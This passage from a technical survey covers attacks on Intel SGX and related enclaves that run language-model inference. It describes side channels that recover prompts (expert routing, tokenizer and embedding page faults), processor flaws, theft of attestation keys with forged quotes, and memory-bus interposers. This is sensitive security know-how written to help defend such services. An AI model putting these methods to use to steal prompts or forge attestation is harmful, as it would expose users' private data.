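*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title but does not cover how an attacker would observe the selections, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. *MoEcho* (2025) addresses this by identifying four side channels that show when and where experts run on a CPU or GPU. It uses them to recover users' inputs and the models' responses. Its experiments used open-source models on laboratory servers.

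An SGX host should easily be able to tell which expert a model selects. Each expert's weights fill thousands of pages that no other expert uses, so a single page fault would identify the expert. This is an inference from the size of the weights.

Another user of the service can use the experts to recover prompts without seeing memory. In some designs, each expert picks a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so different users' tokens compete for places. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used this competition to extract a victim's entire prompt, with an average of 100 queries per token. The attack targeted a two-layer version of Mixtral and relied on how one GPU routine handles ties, so a full-size service may be harder to attack. Still, an enclave that batched different users' requests would not prevent this kind of attack, because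 the attacker only sends ordinary requests.

### The attacks side by side

The table covers the attacks with detailed results.

| Study | Platform | Attacker | Leaking step | Knowledge needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues | SGX | Host that sees every address | ReLU in image classifiers | The network's structure, and the ability to submit pictures | Correct class for 97% (MNIST) and 71% (CIFAR-10) |
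| Adiletta and Sunar | No TEE | Ordinary program that shares the model file | Embedding lookup | The model file | 80–90% of an API key, up to 40% of English tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | No TEE | Ordinary program that shares the model file | Embedding lookup | Layout of the model file | 94.8% similarity for answers, 82.7% for prompts |
| Hornetz and colleagues | TDX | Host | Tokenizer | The vocabulary, and the ability to send prompts | 91.5% (Llama 3.2) and 94.2% (Gemma 3) similarity for prompts |
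| Jo and colleagues | TDX | Host | Skipped neurons | The base model's weights | BLEU above 0.95 for prompts and answers |

### What carries over to SGX

None of the four studies in the table that recovered text from language models used SGX. Still, the page-access part of the TDX attacks should work at least as well on SGX, because an SGX host edits the page tables directly. The tokenizer attack also resembles the page-fault attack that Xu and colleagues ran against a spelling checker on a system that imitated SGX. Both the tokenizer and the spelling checker search a large table for pieces of text.

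An SGX host should also find the token table more easily than a TDX host. llama.cpp normally stores the table's entries in order of token number. Under TDX, the host sees only the virtual machine's physical pages, and the entries are scattered among them, so Hornetz and colleagues needed hours of test prompts. SGX reports page faults by their position in the program's own address space, where the entries are still in order.

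The embedding table may be an even easier target. In Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers:

4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes = 2 pages

Wherever the embedding table starts in memory, each row fills at least one page that holds no other token's data. A host that sees only page faults could therefore identify every token exactly, without the cache measurements that make other attacks noisy. If the developer compresses the embeddings to 4 bits, two tokens share each page, but the host could usually tell which one fits from the context. These conclusions come from a calculation based on the model's dimensions, which assumes that the program reads the table directly and takes no countermeasures.

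The cache part of the tokenizer attack is less certain to work on SGX. Hornetz and colleagues relied on how TDX processors respond when the host tries to read a virtual machine's private memory, and they tested this only on TDX. An SGX host could use Prime+Probe instead, but it is noisier. The host would need a cache attack of some kind to tell tokens apart in the tokenizer, because about 59 of them share a page, but not to identify embedding rows or neurons that fill whole pages.

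It is even less clear how well these attacks would work on large batches. Hornetz and colleagues used a virtual machine with one core, and Jo and colleagues gave each user a separate virtual machine. A busy service tokenizes several prompts at once in different threads. Once the host has made a page available to one thread, the enclave's other threads can read it without causing a fault, so the host would miss some accesses. The host controls scheduling, so it could run the threads one at a time, but users might notice the delay.

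Batching should weaken the attack on skipped neurons too. Suppose a server processes one token from each of 16 users together and reads a neuron's weights if any of the tokens needs them. If a neuron is active for 25% of tokens, and the users' texts are unrelated, the chance that the server reads it is:

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99%

The server would read nearly everything, which would eliminate the leak and most of the saving. In the sparsest model Jo and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives about 21%, so a mixed signal from all 16 users would remain. PowerInfer processes a prompt's tokens one at a time within each layer, and a server that processed a batch this way would still expose each token separately.

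Running several models could help the attacker. If the router, the two medical models and the judge each tokenize the hospital's prompt, the host gets up to four recordings of it and can use one to correct errors in another. The judge also tokenizes the drafts, so a host that can only attack tokenizers would learn the answers too, even if detokenization leaked nothing. However, several models running at once would compete for the caches and disturb cache measurements. None of the studies in the table tested such a service.

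A secret vocabulary would stop the tokenizer attack in its published form. Hornetz and colleagues consider secret vocabularies rare, because companies usually adapt public models without changing the vocabulary. An SGX service could deliver a private vocabulary encrypted after attestation, as it does with weights. But an operator who can also use the service as a customer could submit known words and record which memory pages the enclave accesses for each one. Jo and colleagues say similar profiling could replace knowledge of the weights in their own attack. They also cite a study that recovered a model's parameters from enclaves by combining page faults with single-stepping, so owners cannot assume their weights will stay secret.

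### Whether the choice of model leaks

A service can route each prompt to a specialised model, much as a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to particular experts. The host could probably see which model was chosen, although this is inferred from how SGX works and none of the studies above showed it. If each model has its own enclave, the host can see which enclave becomes busy, as in the earlier example of an oncology model. If the models share an enclave, the host can block access to one page of each model's weights and see which page causes a fault. Almost any page would work, because a dense model reads nearly all its weights for every token.

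Learning which model handled a prompt would take far less effort than recovering its text. The host would need only a rough idea of which pages belong to which model, which it could get by sending a few prompts of its own. It would not need the vocabulary, the weights or any cache measurements. Batching would not completely hide the choice of model, because a rarely used model stays idle until someone needs it.

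A choice among three models carries at most 1.6 bits of information, about a tenth of the amount needed to identify a single token, but it can reveal the most sensitive fact in the prompt, such as that a patient may have cancer. Over a long conversation, the sequence of models could also show how a case develops from diagnosis to treatment.

The router may leak its decision before a specialised model starts. A router is often a small classifier that sorts prompts into a few categories, which is close to what Grover and colleagues attacked in SGX. If it implements ReLU with ordinary branches, a host could train an attack on its own prompts and then predict the category of the hospital's prompts.

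## Processor flaws that expose enclave data and keys

Flaws in the processor can let an attacker read an enclave's memory and registers directly, however carefully programmers wrote its code. The attacks on tokenizers and embedding tables, by contrast, work only because the program's memory accesses depend on the text. Researchers have also used processor flaws to steal the keys used for remote attestation, which puts users of other machines at risk.

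### How cancelled instructions leak data

A processor starts many instructions before it knows whether they should run. It may still be guessing which path a program will take, or checking whether the program may access some data. If the guess was wrong or the check fails, the processor cancels the instructions and discards their results. A transient execution attack recovers data from the traces they leave behind:

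1. The attacker's program tries to read data that it has no right to see.
2. On a flawed processor, the data reaches the next few instructions before the permission check finishes.
3. Those instructions use one byte of the data to choose among 256 places in the attacker's own memory, and read the chosen place.
4. The check fails and the processor cancels everything, but the cache still holds the place they read.
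5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places. The fastest one gives the value of the secret byte.

In the earlier medicine table example, page faults and cache timing narrowed the clinician's choice to a few entries. A transient execution attack could read the number 617 itself. Making the lookup data-oblivious would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on which addresses the enclave uses.

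The researchers who found the flaws below recovered encryption keys and test data from enclaves, not prompts. The risk to a language model's prompts is an inference, but SGX protects a prompt in enclave memory no better than it protects a key.

### Reading the first-level cache

Enclave data is unencrypted in the processor's caches. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) exploited a flaw that let cancelled instructions read enclave data from the first-level cache. The host can load data into that cache without running the enclave, by moving a page out of enclave memory and back in. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues report in *SoK*, a survey of SGX attacks also known as SGX.Fail, that the enclave's registers are exposed too, because the processor saves them in enclave memory at every interruption.

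Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected SGX-enabled Core processors of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, and the survey also lists the first Coffee Lake chips as affected. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. They used it to sign a quote for code running outside SGX, and a remote verifier accepted the quote.

Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode, the processor's updatable internal code, which clears the first-level cache when an enclave exits. Another program on the same core could still read the cache while the enclave runs, so a machine must also have hyper-threading, which runs two threads on one core, turned off to count as fully trusted. *Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) cites an estimate that hyper-threading makes a computer 30% faster, so turning it off would reduce its speed by about 23%.

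Intel's later fixes for this kind of attack also cleared internal buffers whenever the processor switched between programs. In 2020, *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues) showed that clearing the buffers was not enough. It used an attack called CacheOut, which pushes data out of the first-level cache into an already cleared buffer, then reads it there. The test machine had a Core i9-9900K processor and all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation service rated it trustworthy.

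The researchers also attacked the quoting enclave, which stores its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. The enclave erases the sealing key from memory immediately after using it, so they used page faults to stop the enclave just before the erasure. Because the enclave never ran again, no defence in its own code could respond. In five attempts, they correctly read an average of 84% of the bytes they needed. AES expands its key into a series of related keys, and they used the relations between these to find the correct bytes, which took seconds on an ordinary laptop. They could then decrypt the attestation key with the recovered sealing key.

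The flaw behind SGAxe affected Core processors from Skylake, launched in 2015, to Whiskey Lake, launched in 2019. The researchers notified Intel in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June 2020.

### Feeding false values to an enclave

Unlike these attacks, which take data out of the enclave, Load Value Injection puts the attacker's data into it. *LVI*, by Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues, describes how an attacker fills a hidden buffer with a chosen value and then makes one of the enclave's memory reads fail. For a moment, the processor gives the enclave the attacker's value instead of the right one. The enclave's code computes with that value and leaves traces in the cache before the processor cancels the work. For example, a false address could make the medicine program read a secret from elsewhere in the enclave and use it as a position in the table.

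Researchers recovered full AES keys from an SGX enclave with a variant of Load Value Injection (LVI). They reported the flaw to Intel in April 2019, and Intel asked them to keep it secret until 10 March 2020.

Clearing buffers after the enclave exits is too late, because the enclave leaks the data while it is running. The full fix is to insert a barrier after potentially every memory read, so that the processor waits for the real value before continuing. In tests of prototype compilers, this slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 19. If a language model slowed down equally, a discharge letter that normally takes 80 seconds to generate would take about 3 to 25 minutes.

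Intel provided compiler tools that insert the barriers, but the barriers protect an enclave only if they cover all its code, including code the program generates while running. This is a particular problem for inference because some numerical libraries generate their fastest routines at run time.

Current servers probably don't need the barriers. The *LVI* website reports that Core processors of the Ice Lake generation appear unaffected, and third-generation Xeon Scalable servers use the same core design.

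### Leftover data in server processors

In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) described a different flaw in those servers, which lets an attacker read enclave data without using cancelled instructions or timing. A processor's interrupt controller has registers that software can read at fixed memory addresses, but only the first 4 bytes of every 16 hold a defined value. On affected chips, reading the other 12 returned old data from a buffer between the second-level and last-level caches. The host can force an enclave's data through that buffer by repeatedly moving the enclave's pages in and out of enclave memory.

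Only privileged software can read the controller, and major hypervisors hide it from virtual machines, so an SGX host can exploit the flaw but ordinary tenants cannot. The flaw affects Ice Lake and Alder Lake processors, including third-generation Xeon Scalable.

Borrello and colleagues measured the attack on an Ice Lake Core i5. It read 334.8 bytes of enclave memory per second with a 7.8% error rate. It recovered an AES key in 1.35 seconds on average, with a 94% success rate, and an RSA key in about 82 seconds, with a 72% success rate. They also extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave.

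The attack can read only 12 of every 16 bytes in every second cache line, or 37.5% of a stored page. If a server stores each token as a 4-byte number, the host would get 12 of every 32 tokens. At the measured speed, reading the 1,500 accessible tokens of the hospital's 4,000-token prompt would take about 18 seconds. Reading the accessible part of the half-gigabyte KV cache would take almost a week.

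For an attacker who controls the host, stealing the key for the hospital's connection to the enclave would be easier than stealing the whole prompt, because the key is only 16 or 32 bytes long. The host forwards the hospital's messages to the enclave, so it already has the encrypted prompt and could then decrypt all of it.

Borrello and colleagues compared several fixes. Switching the interrupt controller to a newer mode removes the vulnerable addresses and doesn't slow the processor. Clearing all the caches at every enclave exit also works if hyper-threading is off, but it took an average of 321,655 cycles, or about 90 microseconds at 3.6 gigahertz. According to van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, a machine needed both new microcode and hyper-threading turned off to regain trusted status.

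Downfall, which Moghimi published a year later, also uses cancelled instructions. It exploits gather, an instruction that collects values from scattered places in memory. Gather can briefly pick up old data from a buffer that other instructions also use, including those that copy or encrypt text. Larabel (2023) reports in *Intel DOWNFALL* that the flaw affects processors from Skylake to Ice Lake and Tiger Lake. Moghimi's test machines included a third-generation Xeon, but the attack on SGX ran on an older Kaby Lake processor with the latest microcode. It worked without hyper-threading. Moghimi held an enclave at one instruction and recovered its sealing key in four parts, spending ten seconds on each. Some attempts failed and had to be repeated.

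Intel's microcode fix for Downfall stops the gather instruction from passing on unconfirmed data. According to Moghimi, as reported in TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips*, Intel estimates that some workloads could suffer up to 50% overhead. Language model inference may slow down much less, because dense matrix multiplication reads weights in order and rarely uses gather. Fourth-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids) do not have the flaw.

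### Errors caused by low voltage

Plundervolt (2019) is a fault attack, which makes the processor compute wrong results. Many processors let privileged software lower their voltage to save power. If the voltage is slightly too low, the processor keeps running but makes occasional errors. An attacker who causes an error during encryption can work out the key by comparing the faulty result with the correct one.

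The security website defuse.ca reports that researchers recovered RSA and AES keys from enclaves in this way. They also caused errors in multiplications that calculate how much memory a program needs, so that even a program without bugs reserved the wrong amount and became vulnerable to memory corruption. They did not break attestation, although defuse.ca considers it plausible that a well-engineered version of the attack could. A language model's computation consists largely of multiplications, so the same kind of fault might change a dose in the hospital's letter, though the researchers did not test this.

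The survey lists Core generations from Skylake to Ice Lake as affected. Intel's microcode fix blocks software from changing the voltage, and a machine must have this block to count as fully trusted. The block removes one way for the operator to save power, but it adds no work to the enclave's code.

### What a stolen attestation key can do

An attacker can use a stolen attestation key on a different machine from the one it came from. If the operator of the hospital's service extracts a key from another SGX machine, the operator can write a false quote containing the measurement of the approved inference program and a hash of the operator's own public key, then sign it with the stolen key. The hospital's client finds a valid signature, the right measurement and a matching connection, so it sends the prompt. The prompt goes to an ordinary program outside any enclave, where the operator can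 read it. The operator could trick a model owner into releasing the key to the weights in the same way.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues built an emulator that, with a stolen key, can run commercial enclaves on nearly any hardware, including AMD, Arm and Apple processors, while the enclaves still pass attestation.

The group signatures of the older EPID system made key theft more damaging. A group could contain millions of processors, and in anonymous mode an attacker with one stolen key could imitate any of them. DCAP ties each key to a particular processor, so Intel can revoke a key that it knows to be stolen. But Intel may not learn of the theft. Foreshadow, for example, leaves no traces in typical log files.

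One compromised enclave can also expose a whole service if its enclaves share a secret. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Every participating enclave holds the same master secret. The researchers joined the network with a Xeon E-2334 server, passed attestation, and used ÆPIC Leak to extract the secret. They could then decrypt any transaction on the network, past or present, though they tested this only on their own transactions. S3ML's model servers share a private key, which creates the same risk.

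### How Intel repairs a flaw

Intel calls its repair process Trusted Computing Base Recovery. It has to restore trust in attestation as well as fix the processor:

1. Intel releases new microcode or other trusted software, and the operator installs it.
2. The processor's patch level rises. The processor uses this number to derive sealing keys, so a key stolen at the old level does not unlock data that an enclave seals at the new one.
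3. Intel issues new certificates for the processor's attestation keys.
4. Intel publishes new reference data, and verifiers that use it can reject quotes from machines at the old level.

Data that leaked before the repair remains exposed. Secret Network stopped accepting machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, but its design made the master secret very hard to replace, so it could not guarantee the privacy of later transactions either.

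Enclave users cannot rely on an untrusted operating system to install microcode, so Intel traditionally distributed these fixes through the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues checked BIOS updates from six manufacturers for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median delay after disclosure ranged from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days. These figures are optimistic because they exclude products that never received a fix, and they measure when an update became available, not when it was installed. In ordinary software, by comparison, 78.8% of fixes were available by the day of disclosure, according to a study the researchers cite.

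Two months after Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022, its attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete recovery from the flaw by 7 March 2023. After the researchers reported their attack, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for other popular servers and desktops.

When updates are delayed, developers must either reject outdated machines and lose customers who cannot update yet, or accept them and risk an attacker using a known flaw. PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player for PCs, accepted machines that Intel's service had marked out of date. The researchers used Foreshadow to take an attestation key from one such machine and then extracted the disc decryption keys from the program's enclaves. A hospital can be stricter because it deals with one provider's servers instead of millions of home computers.

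Operators can now install some SGX fixes, including the one for Indirect Target Selection, without a BIOS update, but other fixes still require one.

### Flaws reported since 2025

In August 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed two flaws in Xeon 6 processors that affect both SGX and TDX. One is an out-of-bounds write in the memory subsystem, and the other is a faulty security check in the memory interface's configuration. Either could let a privileged user, such as a malicious operator, gain further control. Intel rated both high severity (7.2 out of 10). Its own employees found them, and the advisory describes no demonstrated theft of enclave data.

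The repair requires a new BIOS, and Intel's default reference data did not include it until 12 August 2026. The next recovery, in February 2026, covered only TDX.

On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting a "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake chip. This key decrypts the chip's individual SGX key (Intel, 2026). The problem affects Pentium Silver and Celeron J and N processors in the Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh families. It does not affect TDX. According to Intel, the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current fixes and a recommended write protection, and used flaws dating as far back as 2017.

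No Xeon server is affected, but an attacker may be able to use a cheap PC with an affected chip. If the attacker can turn the chip's SGX key into a working attestation key, a quote from that PC could fool a client that accepts any genuine SGX processor. Intel said it would update its attestation service for the affected chips. A hospital can also protect itself by accepting only the server models that its provider uses, since attestation covers the processor model.

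### What still applies to a patched Xeon server

Intel's table of supported processors covers flaws disclosed since February 2024, and it gives a fix for every one that affects the Xeon generations below. The table here adds the two earlier flaws in third-generation servers and gives the main repairs that a verifier should look for:

| Xeon generation | Flaws that need a repair for SGX |
|---|---|
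| Third | ÆPIC Leak (2022), Downfall (2023), a power-measurement flaw (2024), Indirect Target Selection (2025) |
| Fourth and fifth | The same power-measurement flaw (2024), a control-flow flaw in low-level platform code (August 2025) |
| Xeon 6 | The two memory flaws and the control-flow flaw (all August 2025) |

These repairs and the required settings should stop the published versions of Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall and Plundervolt on such a server. Intel's microcode does not close the side channels described earlier, such as page faults and cache timing, or stop an attacker who connects equipment to the memory hardware.

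A fully patched server can also have undisclosed flaws. Intel knew about both Load Value Injection and Downfall for nearly a year before disclosure. During that time, a hospital could not have used attestation to detect either flaw, because Intel had not published a patch level that fixed it.

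## Attacks through the memory bus

Someone who opens a server's case can steal an enclave's keys even if every patch is installed. Data leaves the processor encrypted and travels to the memory modules over the memory bus, a set of wires that also carries addresses and commands. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can record or interfere with this traffic. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use interposers: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. The first three worked on SGX.

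### Two gaps in the encryption

The first SGX processors kept a counter for every line of memory and updated it with each write. Scalable SGX dropped the counters to protect more memory, which left two security gaps.

The first weakness is that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose an enclave writes one digit at a time to a fixed address, and the processor encrypts 3 as 8,215 and 7 as 1,094. An observer who records 8,215, 1,094 and 8,215 knows that the first and third digits are equal. If the observer can also make the enclave write known digits, they can record the ciphertext for all ten and then decode every later digit at that address without the encryption key.

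A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A 256-bit secret number has far too many, but cryptographic programs often process one in small pieces. A 4-bit piece has only 16 possible values, so an observer with a 16-entry dictionary can recover the whole number from 64 readings.

The second gap is the lack of freshness, meaning that the processor has no record of which value is the latest. Suppose an address holds a dose of 50 milligrams, encrypted as 6,120. A clinician corrects the dose to 5, and the new ciphertext should be 2,877. If an attacker keeps 6,120 in place, or puts back a recorded copy, the enclave reads 50, because the old ciphertext is genuine and decrypts normally.

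Before Scalable SGX existed, Buhren, Gueron and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* that encryption alone does not stop an attacker who can change memory. They imitated AMD's memory encryption in software on a desktop computer and extracted a user's RSA key with a fault attack. Gueron, who worked at Intel, also described the counter-based engine in the first SGX processors.

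### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM targeted DDR4, the memory in third-generation Xeon servers. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer, which records traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack requires physical access to the server, and the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers slowed the memory traffic enough to record it and built a dictionary of ciphertexts. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, they extracted the machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes.

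Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. It is an active device, so it can change what the processor reads. It passes everything through normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

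The delay matters because Scalable SGX relies on trusted firmware to check for addresses that map to the same memory, and the firmware checks only when the server starts. The same team's BadRAM attack in 2024 prompted software fixes from Intel and AMD, but Battering RAM bypasses them.

Intel (2025) confirmed that Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. This is partly because Scalable SGX uses the same memory key for all enclaves on a machine, so ciphertext recorded from one enclave also decrypts for another enclave that later occupies the same address. The researchers also used the attack to corrupt and replay encrypted memory on AMD SEV-SNP.

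Intel suggests an optional cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against redirected addresses. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores, but not on the third-generation servers that the researchers attacked.

### TEE.fail

Newer Xeon servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to record. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5 and tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The equipment again cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

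Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The interposer can observe only one memory channel, and a DDR5 server with SGX or TDX enabled has at least 16. The attacker therefore uses the kernel to place the target data on that channel, and uses a controlled-channel attack to track what the enclave is doing.

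The main target was the provisioning certification enclave, which certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. When it signs something, its code prepares a table of values and selects entries according to successive pieces of a secret one-time number. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table, matched each selection to an entry, and recovered the number from a single signing operation. In this type of signature, the one-time number is enough to calculate the private key:

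private key = (s × k − h) / r

Here k is the one-time number, h is a hash of the signed message, and r and s are the two parts of the signature. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime.

The machines had the status UpToDate, so a verifier would have trusted them fully. Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report for software that ran without protection.

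They used this to attack dstack, a toolkit for running applications under TDX. They presented the Nvidia attestation of another computer's GPU as their own. A front end for a language model then passed both checks while its work ran outside any TEE. They also broke BuilderNet, a TDX system that assembles Ethereum blocks, and showed how a malicious operator could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users.

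Protecting Intel's own enclaves would not be enough. Secret Network shares one master key among its SGX enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it without needing a forged quote, by using a private key they extracted directly from the network's enclave.

Researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a protected virtual machine on AMD, even though the newest version of AMD's protection hides ciphertexts from the host's software. The OpenSSL routine was constant-time code, which keeps timing and memory addresses independent of secrets, but the values it stores still depend on those secrets, so repeated ciphertexts can expose them.

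### DDRop

None of the first three attacks changed the contents of DDR5 memory. TEE.fail could only observe traffic on the bus, and DDR5's redesigned commands make Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer that makes a memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor later decrypts it as if it were new.

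The parts cost $159 per device, excluding design work and assembly. An attacker installs the board in one visit, which takes minutes, and does everything else through software. As in the usual threat model for TEEs, the attacker already controls the host's firmware and its operating system or hypervisor.

The detailed results concern TDX. When the host gives a virtual machine a new page table, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. The attacker drops those writes, so the table keeps prepared data already in memory, which decrypts into entries the attacker chose. A virtual machine that the attacker controls can then map its own memory onto any physical address. This step worked every time and did not require a bug in the victim's software.

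The attacker can use that access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The altered settings decrypt into random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. If the attempts are independent, five of them succeed with this probability:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The attacker copies the memory in readable form and then restores the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

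The second use is forgery, in which the attacker starts a virtual machine with any software, including a backdoor, and overwrites its measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement. The debug attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity, but the forgery also works with cryptographic integrity switched on, because the attacker's machine changes data encrypted under its own key.

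The evidence for SGX is weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues list Scalable SGX among the technologies that lack freshness and that DDRop targets, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack works against it. However, both case studies on the researchers' website attack TDX, and they start from page tables that the TDX module protects. An SGX host can already edit an enclave's page tables, so an attack on SGX would have to drop different writes. SGX servers with DDR5 are exposed in principle, but the TDX results do not show that anyone has used DDRop to read an enclave or forge an SGX quote.

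Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of the security company Fortanix had already reported a potential attack to Intel that needed an interposer capable of replay. Intel acknowledged it in its October 2025 statement about WireTap and Battering RAM.

The four attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Memory and cost | SGX | TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4, under $1,000 | Attestation key | – | – |
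| Battering RAM | DDR4, under €50 | Read and write access to enclave memory | – | Corruption and replay of encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, under $1,000 | Provisioning key, forged reports, an application's private key | Forged reports | Signing keys |
| DDRop | DDR5, $159 in parts | A listed target, without a case study | Memory contents, forged measurement | Interference with protected virtual machines |

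### Diverting prompts with a forged quote

None of these attacks recovered a prompt from an SGX enclave running a language model. An operator who wants prompts can more easily forge the attestation and receive them directly. As with keys stolen through processor flaws, the hospital's client would accept a quote signed with the stolen key and encrypt the prompt for an unprotected server.

Requiring the newest patches prevents some uses of keys stolen through old processor flaws, but it does not stop TEE.fail, which extracted keys from fully updated machines. An attacker can buy a suitable Xeon server, extract its key in private, and use the key to sign quotes for software running elsewhere, without opening a server in the hospital provider's data centre.

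The attack on dstack's language-model front end comes closest to demonstrating this risk, although it used TDX and an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues could sign SGX reports with the same stolen key, so the attack would probably also work against an SGX inference service.

An operator can use a forged quote in more places when a service has several models. Suppose the hospital checks the router, and the router checks the models on the hospital's behalf. The operator can leave the router unchanged and forge a quote only for the judge. The hospital's check succeeds because the router's evidence is genuine, and the false judge receives the prompt and both drafts of the letter.

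The operator has to divert the prompts as they arrive. They cannot use a forged quote to decrypt earlier conversations with a genuine enclave if each connection used fresh keys, as is normal in current versions of TLS.

### What reading a prompt directly would take

To read a prompt from a genuine enclave, an attacker needs an interposer in the server that processes it, and it has to be there while the prompt is in memory. A passive interposer also needs data that suits a dictionary. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which is enough for four token numbers of 4 bytes each. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible combinations is:

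128,256⁴ ≈ 270 billion billion

No one could list every possible ciphertext, but an operator could prepare a dictionary of likely phrases. If the program keeps the current token in a block whose other 12 bytes never change, there are only 128,256 possible ciphertexts, and an operator who is also a customer could collect them by submitting known words. These are calculations from the encryption method, and nobody has published such an attack on an inference server.

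*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who watches the memory bus can extract an enclave's memory access patterns, because the addresses travel unencrypted. The bus carries only requests that miss the processor's caches. Llama 3 8B's embedding table takes about a gigabyte, more than those caches hold, so many of its lookups should appear on the bus, though rows for common words may stay cached. A malicious host can already use page faults to learn which rows the program reads, without opening the machine. Watching the bus would matter more for an enclave that detects suspicious page faults and stops.

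An attacker with an active interposer does not need a dictionary. Battering RAM's access to SGX memory on third-generation servers should extend to tokens, KV caches and connection keys. The connection key is probably the most useful of these, as with ÆPIC Leak.

The lack of freshness protection may also expose servers that reuse memory to another attack. Suppose an enclave clears one user's KV cache and gives the space to the next user. If an attacker drops the right writes, some of the first user's entries could remain, and the model could use the first user's text to answer the second. This would resemble the mix-up that Shi and colleagues caused in vLLM through a software flaw, but nobody has produced it with an interposer.

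### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It published those limits in 2021 and did not issue vulnerability numbers for WireTap or Battering RAM. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

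The vendors did disclose the limit, and they designed these processors for data centres where the operator guards the hardware. Chuang and colleagues accept this description of the design but object that many services use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let any machine with valid attestation join, wherever it is. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing should protect data "even from the cloud provider", which owns the machines. They say an attacker could get to a server through an insider such as a technician, by tampering with it during delivery, or through a government that compels access. Government access is a particular concern for European customers because, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), confidential computing is supposed to be a key technology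 for Europe's sovereign cloud plans.

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as the operator. At a large cloud company, the administrators who control the host's software may never enter the data centre, and the technicians who replace memory modules may have no administrator accounts. The attacks need both kinds of access, so this separation provides protection even though SGX does not enforce it. At a small hosting company, one person may do both jobs, and the vendors' exclusion then leaves out the adversary that the hospital wanted SGX to stop.

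Physical security at the provider protects only the provider's own machines. A client that accepts any genuine Intel processor will still accept a key stolen from a processor elsewhere. Intel implicitly acknowledges this limit when it says platform owners can use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location or accepting only listed processors, and several blockchain services have begun to do so.

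These measures work around the flaw but do not fix it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. A version of SGX with large enclaves and full protection against replay would need new hardware, which Intel is unlikely to build now that it is phasing SGX out.

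## Hardening the inference code and the platform

Only a few steps in language model inference access memory in a way that depends on the prompt. Developers can rewrite those steps to prevent most leaks through page faults and cache timing. Processor flaws and physical attacks require other measures, which the operator has to apply and the user has to check.

### Reading every row

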